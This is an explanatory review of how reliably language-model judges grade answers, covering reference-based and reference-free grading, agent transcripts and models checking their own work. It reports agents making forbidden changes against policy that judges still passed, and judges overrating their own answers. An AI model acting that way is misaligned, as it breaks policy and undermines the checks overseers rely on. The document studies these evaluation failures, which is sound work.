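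The faithfulness prompt required each judge to fail any claim that the reference didn't support and to use no outside knowledge. The correctness prompt included a note that a detail missing from the reference isn't necessarily wrong, and a series of yes-or-no questions to work through.

The table below pools the paper's counts for the three answering models. Valjakka and colleagues count "hallucinated" as the positive result, so their false positives appear here as false rejections. The rates are shares of the 499 answers the annotator passed and the 401 the annotator failed. Each cell gives the figure for the faithfulness prompt first, then the one for the correctness prompt.

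| Judge | Kappa with the annotator | False-rejection rate | False-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.21 → 0.73 | 76% → 15% | 1% → 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.72 → 0.75 | 17% → 11% | 11% → 14% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.43 → 0.72 | 51% → 12% | 4% → 16% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.52 → 0.65 | 34% → 13% | 12% → 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.47 → 0.57 | 36% → 10% | 15% → 34% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.31 → 0.51 | 56% → 19% | 12% → 30% |
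| Llama 3 8B | 0.29 → 0.32 | 43% → 5% | 27% → 65% |

Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 made almost exactly the errors that the definitions predict, with 381 false rejections and four false acceptances. Its verdicts would also have lowered both models' scores sharply and widened the gap between them from 6 points to 18. The annotator judged 55% of Llama's answers and 49% of Mistral's correct, but GPT-5.4 passed only 19% of Llama's and 1% of Mistral's.

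Claude Opus 4.7 had the same prompt but rejected only 17% of the correct answers, compared with GPT-5.4's 76%. Valjakka and colleagues don't identify the reason, but GPT-5.4 may have followed the instructions more literally. Its rate is closer to that of the study's entailment model, which is trained only to decide whether one text follows from another and rejected 94% of the correct answers. If this explanation is right, Claude agreed better with the annotator partly because it ignored some of its prompt. Whatever the reason, a prompt that works well with one strong model as judge can fail badly with another.

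The correctness prompt was longer and more structured than the faithfulness prompt, which could itself have helped. To check, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a structured faithfulness prompt and a brief correctness prompt, and ran GPT-5-mini with all four prompts.

| Kappa for GPT-5-mini | Brief prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Factual correctness | 0.71 | 0.74 |

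Changing the criterion raised kappa by at least 0.3, whereas the extra structure barely improved the correctness prompt and made the faithfulness prompt worse. The brief correctness prompt uses only one sentence to explain that true information absent from the reference is acceptable, and that sentence is easy to add to any judge prompt.

Valjakka and colleagues ran a separate experiment to test directly whether the extra details were causing the false rejections. They took 140 answers that both annotators had passed and had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cut each one down to the core answer without changing or adding words. For example, the reference answer for which city the River Yarra flows through is "Melbourne", and the original answer also included the fact that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria. People checked the shortened versions and discarded two bad ones. The remaining 138 answers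 averaged 16 words, down from 48.

GPT-5-mini, using the faithfulness prompt, rejected 52.9% of the full answers and 23.2% of the shortened ones. Deleting the details turned 45 rejections into passes and four passes into rejections, so the details account for more than half of these false rejections. The judge still rejected 32 answers that had lost most of their extra material and that both annotators had considered correct.

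### The limits of a better prompt

Every judge in the study accepted more wrong answers with the correctness prompt. GPT-5.4's false-acceptance rate rose from 1% to 12%, which was worthwhile given how many false rejections the prompt eliminated. Llama 3 8B's rate reached 65%. All seven judges had passed a short test on applying the rule to simple cases, so Llama probably didn't fail by misinterpreting the instructions. Applying the rule to real answers also requires determining whether the added details are true, and the reference doesn't contain that information.

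This also helps explain why agreement depends so much on answer length. With the correctness prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens (words or parts of words) and 18–19% of complete answers of at least 96 tokens, about four times the rate. The lower rate is close to what Chauhan and colleagues found for short answers.

Longer answers are also harder for people to judge, but agreement between people fell less than the judges' agreement did. More than a quarter of the 900 answers had hit a length limit and been cut off. The two annotators' kappa was 0.75 on these answers and 0.83 on complete ones. GPT-5.4's kappa fell from 0.79 on complete answers to 0.56 on cut-off ones, and Claude's fell from 0.81 to 0.58. Most of the cut-off answers were responses to TruthfulQA, so the type of question may explain part of the fall. But disagreement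 also rose with length among the complete answers for all seven judges. High agreement on one-line answers is therefore weak evidence of high agreement on paragraphs, even when both come with a reference.

### Right answers that the reference omits

An incomplete or out-of-date reference may not include the correct answer. Prompting the judge to accept extra details won't help if a correct answer appears to contradict the reference.

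*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) measured how often this happens in EVOUNA, a dataset for testing graders. EVOUNA contains answers from five question-answering systems, labelled by whether they agree with the references. Feng and colleagues took 998 of these answers and had two annotators label 400 of them for factual correctness. The annotators saw the question and the answer but not the reference, and looked up the facts themselves. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.74, and a third person settled the 44 disagreements.

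After weighting the sample to represent all 998 answers, Feng and colleagues estimated that about 30% of the answers EVOUNA marks wrong are factually correct, while only about 4% of those it marks right are wrong. A match with the reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong. A judge could reproduce EVOUNA's labels perfectly and still reject many correct answers, and validating it against those labels would not reveal these errors.

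The study compared string matching, three judges that saw only the references, and Feng and colleagues' own grading method, FactForm. Some graders give partial credit, so the table shows the average credit each grader withheld from correct answers and gave to wrong ones. For graders that only pass or fail answers, these averages are the false-rejection and false-acceptance rates.

| Grader | Credit withheld from correct answers | Credit given to wrong answers |
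|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 82% | 1% |
| Answer contains a reference | 28% | 6% |
| Judge, correct or incorrect | 20% | 3% |
| Judge, score from 0 to 1 | 17% | 6% |
| Judge, five-point scale | 16% | 7% |
| FactForm | 8% | 7% |

All three judges did much better than exact match, but they still erred mostly by rejecting correct answers. Chae and colleagues found the same pattern in the fire-safety study. In an earlier set of 624 answers that Feng and colleagues used to develop their method, the judge that marked answers correct or incorrect wrongly rejected 66 and wrongly accepted five.

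FactForm relies on the reference when an answer matches it and on other evidence when it doesn't. Before grading, a model writes Wikipedia search queries from the question alone, so the answer can't influence which evidence is found. A second call condenses the retrieved passages into a short note. The judge then fills in a fixed form, recording whether the answer commits to a single response, how that response relates to the references and, if it doesn't match, whether the note supports or contradicts it. If the note is inconclusive, the judge uses its own knowledge. The judge also records any error about what was asked.

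A program converts the form into a score. An answer gets 1 if it matches the reference or the note supports it, and 0 if the note contradicts it. If the judge has only its own knowledge, the score is 0.75 for "correct", 0.5 for "unsure" and 0 for "incorrect". An error about the thing asked cuts the score to a quarter. The judge's overall estimate of the probability that the answer is correct makes up a tenth of the final score.

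FactForm's average error across correct and wrong answers was 7.7%, compared with 11.2% for the best of the other judges. Feng and colleagues fixed the method, measures and success criteria before labelling began, which makes the result more convincing than if they had chosen the comparison afterwards. Retrieval explains only part of the gain, since the error was still 8.7% when FactForm had no note. Much of the gain seems to come from having the judge consider whether an answer that doesn't match the reference could still be right.

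FactForm had a higher error than the plain correct-or-incorrect judge on the answers that EVOUNA marks right, 24.4% against 19.2%. It also costs about four times as much per answer, and its advantage in average error disappeared when GPT-6.1 Terra replaced DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge. If the references are complete and current, simply comparing answers with them is still the better choice.

### How false rejections affect later decisions

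Researchers often use correctness labels to decide when to trust a model's stated confidence, and a judge that rejects correct answers can lead them to the wrong decision. A common measure of confidence is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *Y*)², where *p* is the confidence and *Y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better.

Feng and colleagues give the example of a correct answer for which the model's stated confidence is 1.00 and a recalibration rule lowers it to 0.72. If the grader correctly accepts the answer, the penalty is 0 for the stated confidence and 0.28² = 0.08 for the adjusted one. If the grader wrongly rejects it, the penalties become 1 and 0.72² = 0.52, so the lower confidence looks much better.

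The same thing happens with any two rules *a* and *b*. If the grader gives an answer the score *s* instead of the true label *Y*, the difference between their penalties changes by

−2(*p*ₐ − *p*ᵦ)(*s* − *Y*).

When a judge rejects a correct answer, *s* − *Y* is negative, which always favours whichever rule was less confident in that answer. These errors don't cancel out if they mostly fall on answers where the same rule is less confident.

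In a pilot with 141 answers, exact match marked 42% of the correct answers wrong and accepted no wrong ones. The selected confidence rules beat the model's stated confidence by 0.239 Brier points when scored with exact-match labels, but were worse by 0.103 when scored with human labels. A system that used the selected rules and answered only when its confidence was at least 0.8 would have withheld 57 more correct answers per 100 and only 8 more wrong ones. On a fresh set of questions, the effect was only 0.017 Brier points, and the interval included zero.

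In the pilot, judges given only the references did better than exact match, leading to the same choice of confidence rule as the human labels. On the fresh questions, all three led to a different choice, although the best rules were close. FactForm led to the correct choice in both cases, but Feng and colleagues had developed it on those answers. On the 998 EVOUNA answers, which they had not used to develop it, FactForm narrowly missed the best rule and led to the same choice as the three plain judges.

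## How accurate are judges without a reference answer?

Without a reference answer, a judge's verdicts agree fairly well with those of experts if it can answer the question correctly itself, but otherwise it tends to pass answers that only sound right. Its typical mistake is therefore to accept a wrong answer, whereas judges with a reference mostly err by rejecting correct ones.

### Questions the judge could not answer itself

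Krumdick and colleagues tested this with questions that have definite but difficult answers. Financial analysts wrote BFF-Bench, a set of 160 business and finance questions in 80 two-part conversations. They spent about an hour writing and checking each question and its answer. One question is about how a two-year lease on telephones affects a company's accounts. The team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses.

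Three people marked each response "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure", and the team published these labels as VERDICTS. All three gave the same definite verdict on 54% of the responses. The team excluded the 14% that had no majority verdict or a majority of "not sure". The results therefore cover only responses on which most of the experts agreed, and judges would probably do worse on the rest.

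Five of the six models then graded the responses with no reference answer, with the judge's own answer as the reference, and with a human-written reference. They graded responses singly and in pairs. The team reported results separately for questions the judge had answered correctly and questions it had got wrong.

| GPT-4o's kappa with the experts | No reference | Its own answer | Human-written reference |
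|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, questions it had answered correctly | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Pairwise, questions it had answered wrongly | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Single, questions it had answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Single, questions it had answered wrongly | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

Every pair contained one right and one wrong response, so a different mix of answers can't explain the fall from 0.78 to 0.30. The mix does differ between the two single-grading rows, so those figures are best compared within each row. In single grading without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa on questions it had got wrong was 0.16 ± 0.14, barely above chance. The human-written reference raised it to 0.81 on the same responses, so GPT-4o could compare a response with the correct answer well enough, and its only problem was not having that answer.

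The other four judges followed the same pattern. On questions they had answered wrongly, their single-grading kappas ranged from 0.03 to 0.18 without a reference and from 0.56 to 0.69 with a human-written one. Across all questions, Qwen 2.5 7B with a human-written reference (kappa 0.63) did better than the much larger GPT-4o without one (0.47). Rewording the prompt made little difference.

Having the judge solve the problem first is a common remedy that helped GPT-4 in the original MT-Bench study, though the table shows its limits. GPT-4o's own answers helped on questions it could solve, but on the others the prompt presented its wrong answer as "always correct". In pairwise grading, none of the five judges did better on the questions it had got wrong when given its own answer than when given no reference.

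The study favours judges given the human-written references, because they saw the same references as the annotators, who were told to grade as if the references were correct. A judge without the reference could therefore disagree with the annotators by being right where the reference was wrong. The analysts had checked the references repeatedly, so this probably explains only a small part of such large differences.

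### Wrong references

A wrong reference can be worse than none. Krumdick's team edited correct references so that the final answer was wrong, then compared several kinds of reference on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Across the five judges, kappa was 0.69 with human-written references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the edited ones. References taken from unrelated questions did not lower kappa (0.50), perhaps because the judges could detect they were irrelevant.

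Benchmarks can contain faulty references. GPT-4 wrote the references for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues checked all 40 and found a wrong answer or invalid reasoning in 15. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 dropped a minus sign and gave the area as 0 instead of 3. A judge that followed this reference would mark every correct response wrong.

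It may be enough for people to check model-written reference answers instead of writing their own. Using GPT-4o's answers as references, after people had confirmed they were correct, gave a kappa of 0.61, close to the 0.69 for human-written references.

Judges don't always follow the reference. Krumdick's team found cases where a judge detected an error in an edited reference and correctly passed the response, although most of the unexpected passes came from faulty reasoning. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped the references in four question-answering datasets and found that even strong judges often graded from prior knowledge instead of the reference they were given. Larger models had the same problem. Such a judge can pass a right answer despite a faulty reference, but it can also overrule a correct reference when its prior knowledge is wrong.

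### A judge's own answers

With every kind of reference, the judges on average passed wrong answers more often when the answers were their own. The gap was especially wide with no reference or with the judge's own answer as the reference, but a human-written reference narrowed it. Krumdick and colleagues treat this as a sign of self-preference, models' tendency to overrate their own work.

But some of the gap would exist even without favouritism. A judge's own wrong answers all come from questions it got wrong, where it is a poor judge of anyone's answers, while many of the other models' wrong answers are to questions it can solve. A fair test of favouritism would compare how the judge scores its own wrong answers with how it scores other models' wrong answers to the same questions.

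### Passing nearly everything

Judges also accept too many wrong answers on tasks where several different answers can be right. For *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Experts labelled each comment from six of the models as valid or invalid, and 14 models judged the same comments. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Jain's team calls this "agreeableness bias".

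Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so raw agreement hides the problem. A judge that passes 96% of valid comments and fails 25% of invalid ones will agree with the experts on

0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.25 = 90.7%

of comments. Passing everything would give 92.5%. The judge's kappa is about 0.24.

Such a judge is also poor at comparing models. The experts found 95.4% of Claude 3 Opus's comments valid and 86.5% of GPT-4's, a gap of 8.9 points. The judge's error rates would multiply that gap by 0.96 + 0.25 − 1 = 0.21, so its scores would show a gap of only 1.9 points.

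Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It failed 53.5% of the invalid comments but passed only 83.8% of the valid ones. Its scores would show a gap of 3.3 points between the two models, although its raw agreement on this mix would be only about 82%.

The bias also appears outside programming. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on general prompts and found that, without a reference, their ratings bunched near the top of the scale. The judges rated overall quality, so the results don't show how many false statements they accepted.

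### Do better models solve the problem?

The judges in Krumdick's study date from 2024. Its results suggest that stronger models should judge better, since a model that can answer more of a benchmark's questions should also grade more of the responses well. Claude Opus 4.6's high score on JudgeBench suggests that judges have improved. Stronger judges are also less sensitive to the order of the answers. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), reversing the order changed 32% of a very small Qwen model's verdicts and 12–15% of the much stronger MiniMax models' verdicts.

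Benchmarks get harder as models improve. A benchmark can separate the best models only while they still get some of its questions wrong, so developers replace it when they no longer do. A judge about as capable as the models it grades will probably fail many of the same questions. Llama 3.3 70B, a judge in Krumdick's study, answered 85% of the MT-Bench questions correctly but only 46% of the finance questions.

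Better models therefore help most as judges when they are clearly stronger than the models they grade, or when the benchmark is old. They help least when grading frontier models, where no stronger judge is available and the scores attract the most attention.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that the leniency has persisted. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to accept wrong answers when they had no reference answer. Adding a reference answer reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and on the subset with human labels, the changes generally brought the verdicts closer to those labels.

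*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to grade a small model's answers to students' questions about policies. GPT-5.4 saw the passages the assistant had retrieved, but no reference answer. Its correctness scores averaged 1.44 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 1.24 from people, and its agreement with them was only 0.14 (kappa). The averages were almost equal for whether the passages supported the answer, and kappa was 0.40. A judge can use retrieved passages to check whether an answer follows from them, but not whether the assistant found the right passages.

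Neither study fully repeats Krumdick's experiment with current judges. The student study covers one run of one small model, and Kranti and Vajjala had human labels for only some of their data. The two studies are good evidence that newer judges can still be too generous, but not good evidence of how often the strongest judges are too generous.

### Panels, searching and abstaining

Several judges are better than one only if they make different mistakes. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) took true claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and made them false by changing a number or a name. Three small judges from different developers then graded each claim without a reference. All three accepted a false claim 3 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent when a number had been changed, and 18 times as often when a name had been changed.

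If each judge wrongly accepted 20% of false claims, three independent judges would all accept the same false claim 0.8% of the time (0.2³). At 18 times that rate, the judges would do so more than 14% of the time. People are unlikely to check a unanimous verdict because it looks safest. When the same three judges had trusted evidence to read, they never unanimously accepted a false claim. The labels come from the dataset and the deliberate changes, not from new human grading, and the judges were small models.

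Jain's 14 judges show the same limit. Their majority vote caught only 19.2% of invalid comments. Rejecting a comment whenever at least four judges called it invalid raised that to 30.9%.

A judge can also search the web when it is uncertain. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had the judge grade an answer from memory and measured its uncertainty. If the uncertainty was below a set limit, the verdict stood. Otherwise the judge searched the web and graded again, and it gave no verdict if its uncertainty was still above a second limit. The team set both limits using answers with known labels, to keep the error rate among accepted verdicts below a chosen level.

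With an allowed error rate of 20%, Qwen3-14B settled about 45% of TriviaQA answers without searching. That rate is high for comparing similar models, and a lower one would leave more answers for people to grade. The method still needs labels to set the limits. Badshah and colleagues took theirs from answer keys, so their error rate measures disagreement with the keys, even where the keys omit a correct answer.

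### What a judge must be shown

A judge can't always make up for missing information with knowledge or reasoning. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then answered that the passages didn't give a cost. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in any of three runs. When it was also shown the passages, the judge pointed out that the first one gave a range of $100–300 per square foot.

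Three judges were tested on claims labelled by whether a source document supports each one. Without the source, their balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587, little better than guessing. With it, their balanced accuracy was 0.775 to 0.795. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but price made far less difference to accuracy than access to the source. The judges' need for the source is unsurprising, because the labels record faithfulness to it. The result still matters for anyone who gives a judge only the question and the answer and hopes that a better model will make up for the missing context.

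Judges can agree closely with human annotators when they have the source. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash agreed with two annotators on 90% and 95% of claims from AI search answers, and GPT-5.2 agreed on 82% and 94%. These figures measure faithfulness to the source, not factual correctness.

Giving a judge more material doesn't always make it more accurate. Kumar and colleagues found that showing the judge a news article improved its precision (the share of its complaints that were justified), but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that improvement. Many different summaries of an article are acceptable, so the judge may have treated harmless differences from the reference as errors. References did help on questions with a single answer. Judges found almost as many errors with only the most relevant 11% of a source as with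 the full text.

A judge that lacks the necessary material can also make a model's work worse if the model revises it using the judge's feedback. In one experiment, a model's answers initially met 84% of the constraints in its instructions. After it revised them using feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions, they met 70%. When it was instead told to revise them without any feedback, they met 87%. Most deployed judges see at least the user's request, but the drop was nearly as large when the judge saw the request without the constraints.

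### Judging what an agent did

An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task, such as changing a flight booking. A judge usually reads a transcript of what the agent wrote and did. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested such judges on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers under a written policy. The benchmark's own scoring compares the final state of the database, and any required actions, with a correct record.

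Im ran 2,160 episodes, each covering one customer's request, and had GPT-4.1-mini judge every transcript twice. The two verdicts matched in 98.2% of episodes, but the judge agreed with the benchmark's scoring in only 56.2%. It passed 92% of the episodes that the benchmark marked as failures. A conversation can end politely even though the agent cancelled a booking against policy.

Im and a colleague labelled whether the agent had handled the request correctly in 120 episodes, without seeing any automatic verdicts. They agreed on 84% of the episodes (kappa 0.69) and settled their disagreements in a meeting. When these labels were weighted to represent all 2,160 episodes, the judge agreed with them 58.4% of the time, compared with 56.8% for passing every episode. The judge wrongly passed 39.9% of all episodes and wrongly failed 1.8%. People failed about 43% of the episodes, and the judge passed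 roughly nine in ten of those.

Im then gave stronger judges the full transcripts, with and without the policy document. The table also includes a simple rule that uses no model and checks only whether the agent changed the database when the task called for a change. The last two columns give each method's results on 11 episodes in which the agent made a forbidden change and 55 in which people found nothing wrong.

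| Method | Agreement with people on the task | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass everything | 56.8% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.7% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 61.5% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |
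| Simple rule | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's scoring | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly better than the older judges, which supports the case for stronger models, but it still passed six of the 11 forbidden changes. Adding the policy document had almost no effect on the weaker judges but made Sol far too strict, so that it failed 40 of the 55 correct episodes instead of 11. A judge may need the policy to recognise a violation and still apply it badly, so anyone who adds material to a judge's prompt should check the new verdicts against human labels. Eleven forbidden changes are too few for precise rates, and both annotators came from the same organisation, but the increase in wrongly failed episodes is too large to dismiss.

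The simple rule did about as well as Sol because it used one piece of the correct answer, whether the database should change at all. It doesn't check whether a change was the right one, so it missed 25 episodes where a change was expected but the agent made it with the wrong content or at the wrong time. But recording whether each type of request should lead to a change takes much less work than specifying the whole final state, and a company could do it for its own agents without a full set of reference answers.

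## Can a model tell whether its own answer is right?

In most published tests, a model that checks its own answers confirms nearly all the right ones but also accepts most of the wrong ones. Its rejections are therefore much more informative than its acceptances. Most of these tests use an answer key or errors that the researchers planted, rather than human labels, so the results depend on how good the key is or how realistic the errors are.

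### Three ways of asking

Suppose a model has answered that Percy Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*. A developer can ask it for the probability that this is true. The developer can also ask for a critique in the same conversation, where the model's earlier text is still in context, or paste the question and answer into a new session without saying where the answer came from.

All three methods test whether the model detects the error. Correcting it is a separate task, because the model must also produce "Mary Shelley". A model may reject an answer without being able to give a better one. It may also fix an error without detecting it, by solving the problem again and getting a different result. Studies that report only accuracy before and after revision therefore can't show how well a model detects errors.

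### The first studies

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic researchers had a model propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, so about 80% of the answers they gave an 80% probability were right. The method also gave encouraging results on open-ended questions, and it worked better when the model saw several of its own attempts before assessing one.

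*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders and colleagues, 2022), another early paper, tested whether a model's critiques help people evaluate answers. Human labellers who could read the critiques found more flaws, took only slightly longer, and rated the answers lower. However, the largest increase was in minor flaws, and lower ratings don't show that the labellers had become more accurate.

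In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues reported that models often failed to improve on reasoning tasks when they revised their answers without outside feedback. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, note that some apparent successes at self-correction depended on information from the answer key. In a 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi and colleagues concluded that self-correction works when the model gets reliable outside feedback.

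OpenAI had more success by training models specifically to criticise code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested these critics, known as CriticGPT, on code with errors that models had made naturally. Human raters preferred the critics' reviews to human-written ones in 63% of cases. The critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but they also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. This is some of the best evidence from human evaluation of model critiques, but an ordinary model checking its own work may do much worse than these specially trained critics.

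### How many of their own errors models catch

In *The Riddle of Reflection*, Abhinav, Saxena and colleagues (2025) gave five models 96 traditional riddles in each of seven Indian languages, then showed each model its own answers and asked whether they were correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, accepted all of its right answers and rejected only 4.34% of its wrong ones. It had solved 39% of the riddles, and 40% of the answers it accepted were right, so its approval was almost no evidence that an answer was correct.

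The answer key may exaggerate this failure. A riddle can have more than one good answer, so some of the answers that Gemini accepted but the key marked wrong may have been reasonable. Abhinav and colleagues conclude that better solvers are worse at recognising their errors, but five models are too few to establish this. Llama 4 Maverick solved only 15% of the riddles, yet it caught just 10% of its errors.

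Trivia questions leave less room for alternative answers. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, answer about 7,200 of them and then check its answers. Its answers matched the answer key 75.5% of the time. When checking, it accepted 98% of its right answers and rejected 32% of its wrong ones. It therefore rejected about 9% of all its answers, and about 84% of those were wrong. Of the answers it accepted, 82% were right, only slightly more than the 75.5% before the check.

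*RiddleBench* (Halder, Saji and colleagues, 2025) used logic puzzles from mock entrance exams for the Indian civil service. QwQ 32B, an open reasoning model, was asked to assess reasoning that had led to a wrong answer. It flagged 17.3% of its own flawed reasoning and 44.1% of DeepSeek-R1's. In some of the remaining attempts, it ran out of space before reaching a verdict. Excluding those raises the figures to 20% and 49%, so unfinished attempts don't explain the gap.

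In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026), three older models looked for errors in their own solutions to school mathematics problems. Claude 3 Haiku detected 15 of 148 errors, DeepSeek-Chat 17 of 30 and GPT-3.5 137 of 168.

All the figures below use answer keys.

| Model | Task | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Riddles | 4% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Riddles | 10% | 97% |
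| Llama 4 Scout | Riddles | 42% | 96% |
| Mistral Saba | Riddles | 44% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Trivia | 32% | 98% |
| QwQ 32B | Logic puzzles | 17% | not tested |
| Claude 3 Haiku | School mathematics | 10% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-Chat | School mathematics | 57% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | School mathematics | 82% | not tested |

GPT-3.5 has the highest detection rate, but Li tested error detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%. Without the missing figures in the last column, we can't tell whether GPT-3.5 recognised errors or just tended to call solutions wrong. The missing figures also make the difference between DeepSeek-Chat and Claude 3 Haiku hard to interpret, and DeepSeek-Chat's rate is based on only 30 errors.

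### Confidence as a self-assessment

A numerical confidence can carry more information than a yes-or-no verdict. Kumaran and colleagues also asked Gemma how confident it was in each trivia answer. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one has the higher confidence 74% of the time, counting ties as half. The same measure for Gemma's yes-or-no verdicts is (0.98 + 0.32)/2, or 65%, and guessing would give 50%. Developers can also use the confidence number to choose how cautious to be, for example by sending every answer below 90% to a person.

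The probability the model assigned to the words of its answer as it wrote them did about as well, at 76%. But among Gemma's wrong answers, these probabilities were useless for predicting which ones it would later reject (48%), while its stated confidence was a fairly good guide (74%). Gemma's assessment of a finished answer therefore draws on something other than these probabilities.

Kumaran and colleagues looked for this assessment in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They trained a simple classifier to predict Gemma's later verdict from the activations at the line break just after the answer, before any request to check the answer. On wrong answers, the classifier scored 0.958 on the same scale, compared with 0.715 for the best combination of outward signals such as stated confidence.

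The classifier's high score was for predicting whether Gemma would accept an answer, and Gemma accepted 68% of its wrong answers. The result shows that much of the verdict is settled before anyone asks for it, but it doesn't show that the network reliably records which answers are true. The activations were much less informative about which errors Gemma could fix. When Gemma replaced a wrong answer, they predicted whether the new answer would be right with a score of 0.614, while the outward signals did no better than chance.

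### The self-correction blind spot

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models fail to correct errors that they have the knowledge to fix. Tsui put the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, the wrong answer appears as the beginning of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. The blind spot is

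1 − (share of problems solved when the error is in the model's reply)/(share solved when it is in the user's message).

A model that solved 60% of the problems after a user's error and 15% after its own would have a blind spot of 75%. The average blind spot across 14 open models was 64.5%. None was a reasoning model, which is trained to write out long working before it replies. The errors included trivial slips, faults that GPT-4.1 inserted into mathematics solutions, and real mistakes from other models' solutions. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the final answers against the answer key, and Tsui checked 100 of the grades from each dataset by hand.

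The test measures whether a model corrects itself without being asked. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, and a request for a critique may well have a similar effect. The 64.5% figure is therefore not an estimate of the share of errors a model would miss if asked to review its answer.

The planted errors also make the problem look larger than it is in ordinary use. Tsui separately collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as the minimum share that the models knew enough to catch. The models may have been able to catch the rest under other conditions, or may not have known enough to do so.

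### Does a fresh session help?

If a model overlooks errors because they are in its own earlier text, moving the review to a fresh session should help. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with 30 pieces of work in Korean, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them, planted five errors in each, and then reviewed them either in the original session or in a new one. An automatic matcher compared its findings with the 150 planted errors.

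The fresh session had an F1 of 28.6% and the original session 27.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.26). F1 combines the share of findings that matched a planted error with the share of planted errors found. The fresh session reported fewer false alarms, but the original session found slightly more of the planted errors (28.3% against 27.1%).

Song first reported a clear advantage for the fresh session, based on the first of three runs, where it led by 37.2% to 25.7%. In the second run, the original session led by 28.6% to 25.0%. Song later excluded the original session's third run because 92% of its descriptions of errors appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so they may not have been genuine model output. That run scored 19.4%, and including it would have made the fresh session's advantage significant (p = 0.043). Whether the advantage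 is significant therefore depends on one doubtful run, and the other reviews by Claude have no raw output to check them against.

The two sessions also differed in what Claude could see. In the original session it could see the request as well as the finished work, but in the fresh session it saw only the finished work. In another condition, where the fresh session included the request, F1 was 23.8%, lower than in the original session. This doesn't support the idea that removing the conversation history is enough.

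The scoring adds further uncertainty. A finding on the right line could count as a match even if it described a different problem, while a real fault that nobody had planted counted as a false alarm. The matcher also compared words with Korean descriptions of the errors, but 20 of the 30 fresh reviews in the first run were in English, so the fresh sessions may have lost some matches. The data neither establish nor rule out that a fresh session helps. A second review in the same session seems a poor use of effort, since its F1 was only 21.7%, significantly lower than that of one fresh review.

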